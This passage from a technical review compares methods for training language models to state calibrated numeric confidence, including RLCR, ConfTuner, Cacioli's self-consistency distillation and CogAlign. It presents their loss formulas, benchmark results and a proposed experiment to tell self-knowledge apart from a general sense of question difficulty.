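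The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving the number, but that explains little of the improvement. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. The model trained only on correctness still had an error of 0.34 when it wrote the same kind of analysis.

Later work has changed the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards computed across questions, and finds that once these are in place, removing the Brier term makes little difference or even helps. The Brier penalty is evidently one of several workable ways to train a model's stated number.

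### Training the confidence tokens directly

Reinforcement learning has to sample a number before it can reward it. ConfTuner, a method by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead uses the probabilities of all the numbers the model could have written. After the model has answered, the researchers take the probability *qᵢ* of each confidence token from 0 to *N* and compute

$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

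The loss is the squared difference between the stated confidence and *y*, averaged over the probabilities the model gives to each confidence, where *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" and gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4. The answer is wrong, so the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Training lowers the loss by moving probability from "90" to "50" and below. If the model is right on 30% of the questions that the network represents similarly to this one, the average loss on them is lowest when all the probability is on "30".

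The method needs only one answer per question and a label for whether that answer was right. It also trains the model to put all its probability on one number, so an ideally trained model would have no spread over digits for Merdjanovska and colleagues to recover with their weighted average.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on five datasets, including HotpotQA:

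| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Some failures don't show in the averages. Qwen's calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.421, even though it had trained on that kind of question. Accuracy also sometimes fell. For example, Llama's dropped from 71.1% to 66.8% on a set of multi-step reasoning questions.

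Llama's improvement carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Although it was trained only on percentages, its AUROC also rose from 0.572 to 0.651 when the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low", and from 0.624 to 0.682 when they asked it to express uncertainty in prose and had GPT-4o rate the wording. A habit tied to particular digits wouldn't transfer like this, so the training must have affected something that numerical and verbal expressions of confidence share.

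### Right answers and repeated answers

RLCR and ConfTuner compare stated confidence with whether the answer is correct, so they teach calibration. To teach faithfulness, developers would have to compare stated confidence with how often the model gives the same answer across repeated samples, regardless of whether that answer is correct. The difference is largest for consistent errors. If a model wrongly answers "Chicago" ten times out of ten, calibration training should push its stated confidence towards 0%, while faithfulness training should push it towards 100%.

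Methods that use a model's samples often mix the goals of matching its accuracy and matching its consistency. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B and counted how many were correct. The target confidence rose from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. Despite the title, these targets measure accuracy rather than consistency, because ten identical wrong answers are perfectly consistent but would give a target of 5%.

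Cacioli preregistered a plan to train the model only on the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. After training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan, the study had to stop. The filter had removed almost every example with a low confidence target, so the model could do well in training by always writing a high number.

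Cacioli then made an unplanned attempt with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control with the targets shuffled among the questions, it was 0.501, so learning the format alone didn't produce the gain. The model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and on 77.1% of those it gave 95%, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell by more than seven points, so the targets described samples from the model before training changed it.

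Cacioli describes the result as compressing the information in ten samples, which has an AUROC of 0.999, into a single stated number. The 0.999 figure is a misleading benchmark because counting the correct samples requires knowing the right answers. The fair comparison would be agreement among the samples.

Li, He and colleagues combine accuracy with the spread of wrong answers. Their method, CogAlign, also takes ten samples and groups them by meaning. If *a* is the share that are correct, *H* the entropy of the wrong answers divided by ln 10, and *u* the share of "I don't know" replies, the target is

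$$\text{target}=\begin{cases}0.25\,(1-u)(1-H) & \text{if } a=0\\ a+0.25\,(1-a)\,H & \text{if } a>0\end{cases}$$

In the second case, *H* also counts "I don't know" as one of the wrong answers. The table compares this target with the two pure ones:

| Ten samples | Share correct | Agreement on the commonest answer | CogAlign target |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis ten times | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| St. Louis seven times, Chicago three | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
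| Chicago ten times | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Ten different wrong cities | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The target is therefore much closer to accuracy than to agreement. Li, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to move stated confidence towards this target, and added a small reward for right answers. Across the two training datasets, calibration error fell from 0.265 to 0.075 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.273 to 0.078 in Mistral 7B, while accuracy hardly changed. AUROC rose from 0.594 to 0.642 in Llama and from 0.610 to 0.727 in Mistral. Calibration error and AUROC also improved on four datasets that the models hadn't trained on. For example, Llama's calibration error on science questions fell from 0.228 to 0.063.

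One of the comparison models comes closer to a test of faithfulness training, because its target was based only on semantic entropy. The Llama version's calibration error was 0.115, also well below the starting value. If it had learned to report the spread of its own answers, it should have stated high confidence on questions that Llama always answered correctly and low confidence on questions where Llama gave widely scattered wrong answers. Its average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 7.29 for the first group and 6.58 for the second. That gap of 0.71 is little better than the gap of 0.62 before training.

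CogAlign separated the two groups much better, at 9.14 and 5.44, but the model was still far too confident on the scattered questions. The target for every one of them was below 0.5 on the ten-point scale by CogAlign's own formula.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

A model could learn all these targets without access to its answer distribution, by stating lower confidence on questions that are hard for models like it. CogAlign's training even encourages this, because every answer to a question has the same target. If the model answers "St. Louis" seven times and "Chicago" three times, the target for both answers is 70%.

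Cacioli's results fit that explanation. The trained model could separate easy questions from hard ones, but its discrimination did not reliably improve among questions of similar difficulty, and it fell for questions of medium difficulty. The model had little to learn from in the training data, since it had got 85% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time.

ConfTuner offers a more direct test. Li, Wu and colleagues had the trained Llama state its confidence before answering. Its average AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.595 for the untrained model in the same order and 0.674 for the trained model when it answered first. The model could therefore make much of the improvement using the question alone. This doesn't prove that the stated confidence reflects only the question's difficulty, because a model may foresee its answer before writing it, as Nakkiran and colleagues'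 theory suggests.

They also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's answer distribution, yet its ratings had a lower calibration error than GPT-4o's own (0.097 against 0.164) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.628 against 0.595). About three quarters of the gain in AUROC came from one of the five datasets. Good stated confidence evidently doesn't require self-knowledge. Damani and colleagues found similar evidence with a separate classifier, which read another model's solutions and predicted their correctness on HotpotQA almost as well as RLCR did (AUROC 0.66 against 0.69). But on other datasets, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.58 while RLCR's stayed at 0.68. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may benefit from using the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution.

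Transfer between subjects gives mixed evidence. Training on HotpotQA with ConfTuner raised Llama's AUROC on school mathematics from 0.503 to 0.701, about as much as training on mathematics did. A list of obscure topics learned from HotpotQA would not help with arithmetic, so the model must have learned something more general. In the other direction, training on mathematics cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.480 to 0.231 but lowered AUROC from 0.688 to 0.655, so the model had become less confident without becoming better at recognising its errors.

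Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence in competing answers added up to 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1. On other datasets they were often above 1, though closer to it than those of the model trained only on correctness. Totals near 1 are some evidence that the model divides its confidence among the alternatives, but a sense of how difficult the question is could also produce them. If a question usually draws three different answers and the model gives each a third, the total is 1 even if the model can't tell which answer is best.

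An experimenter could separate self-knowledge from a general sense of difficulty by training two models to state how often their sampled answers agree, then having each predict both its own agreement and the other's on new questions. The informative questions would be those that one model answers consistently and the other doesn't. A model relying on a general sense of difficulty would predict both about equally well, whereas a model with access to its own distribution should predict itself better. The experimenter could then retrain one model to vary its answers to a few questions that it used to answer consistently, without further training on confidence. If its stated confidence fell on just those questions, difficulty couldn't explain the change, because the questions would be the same.
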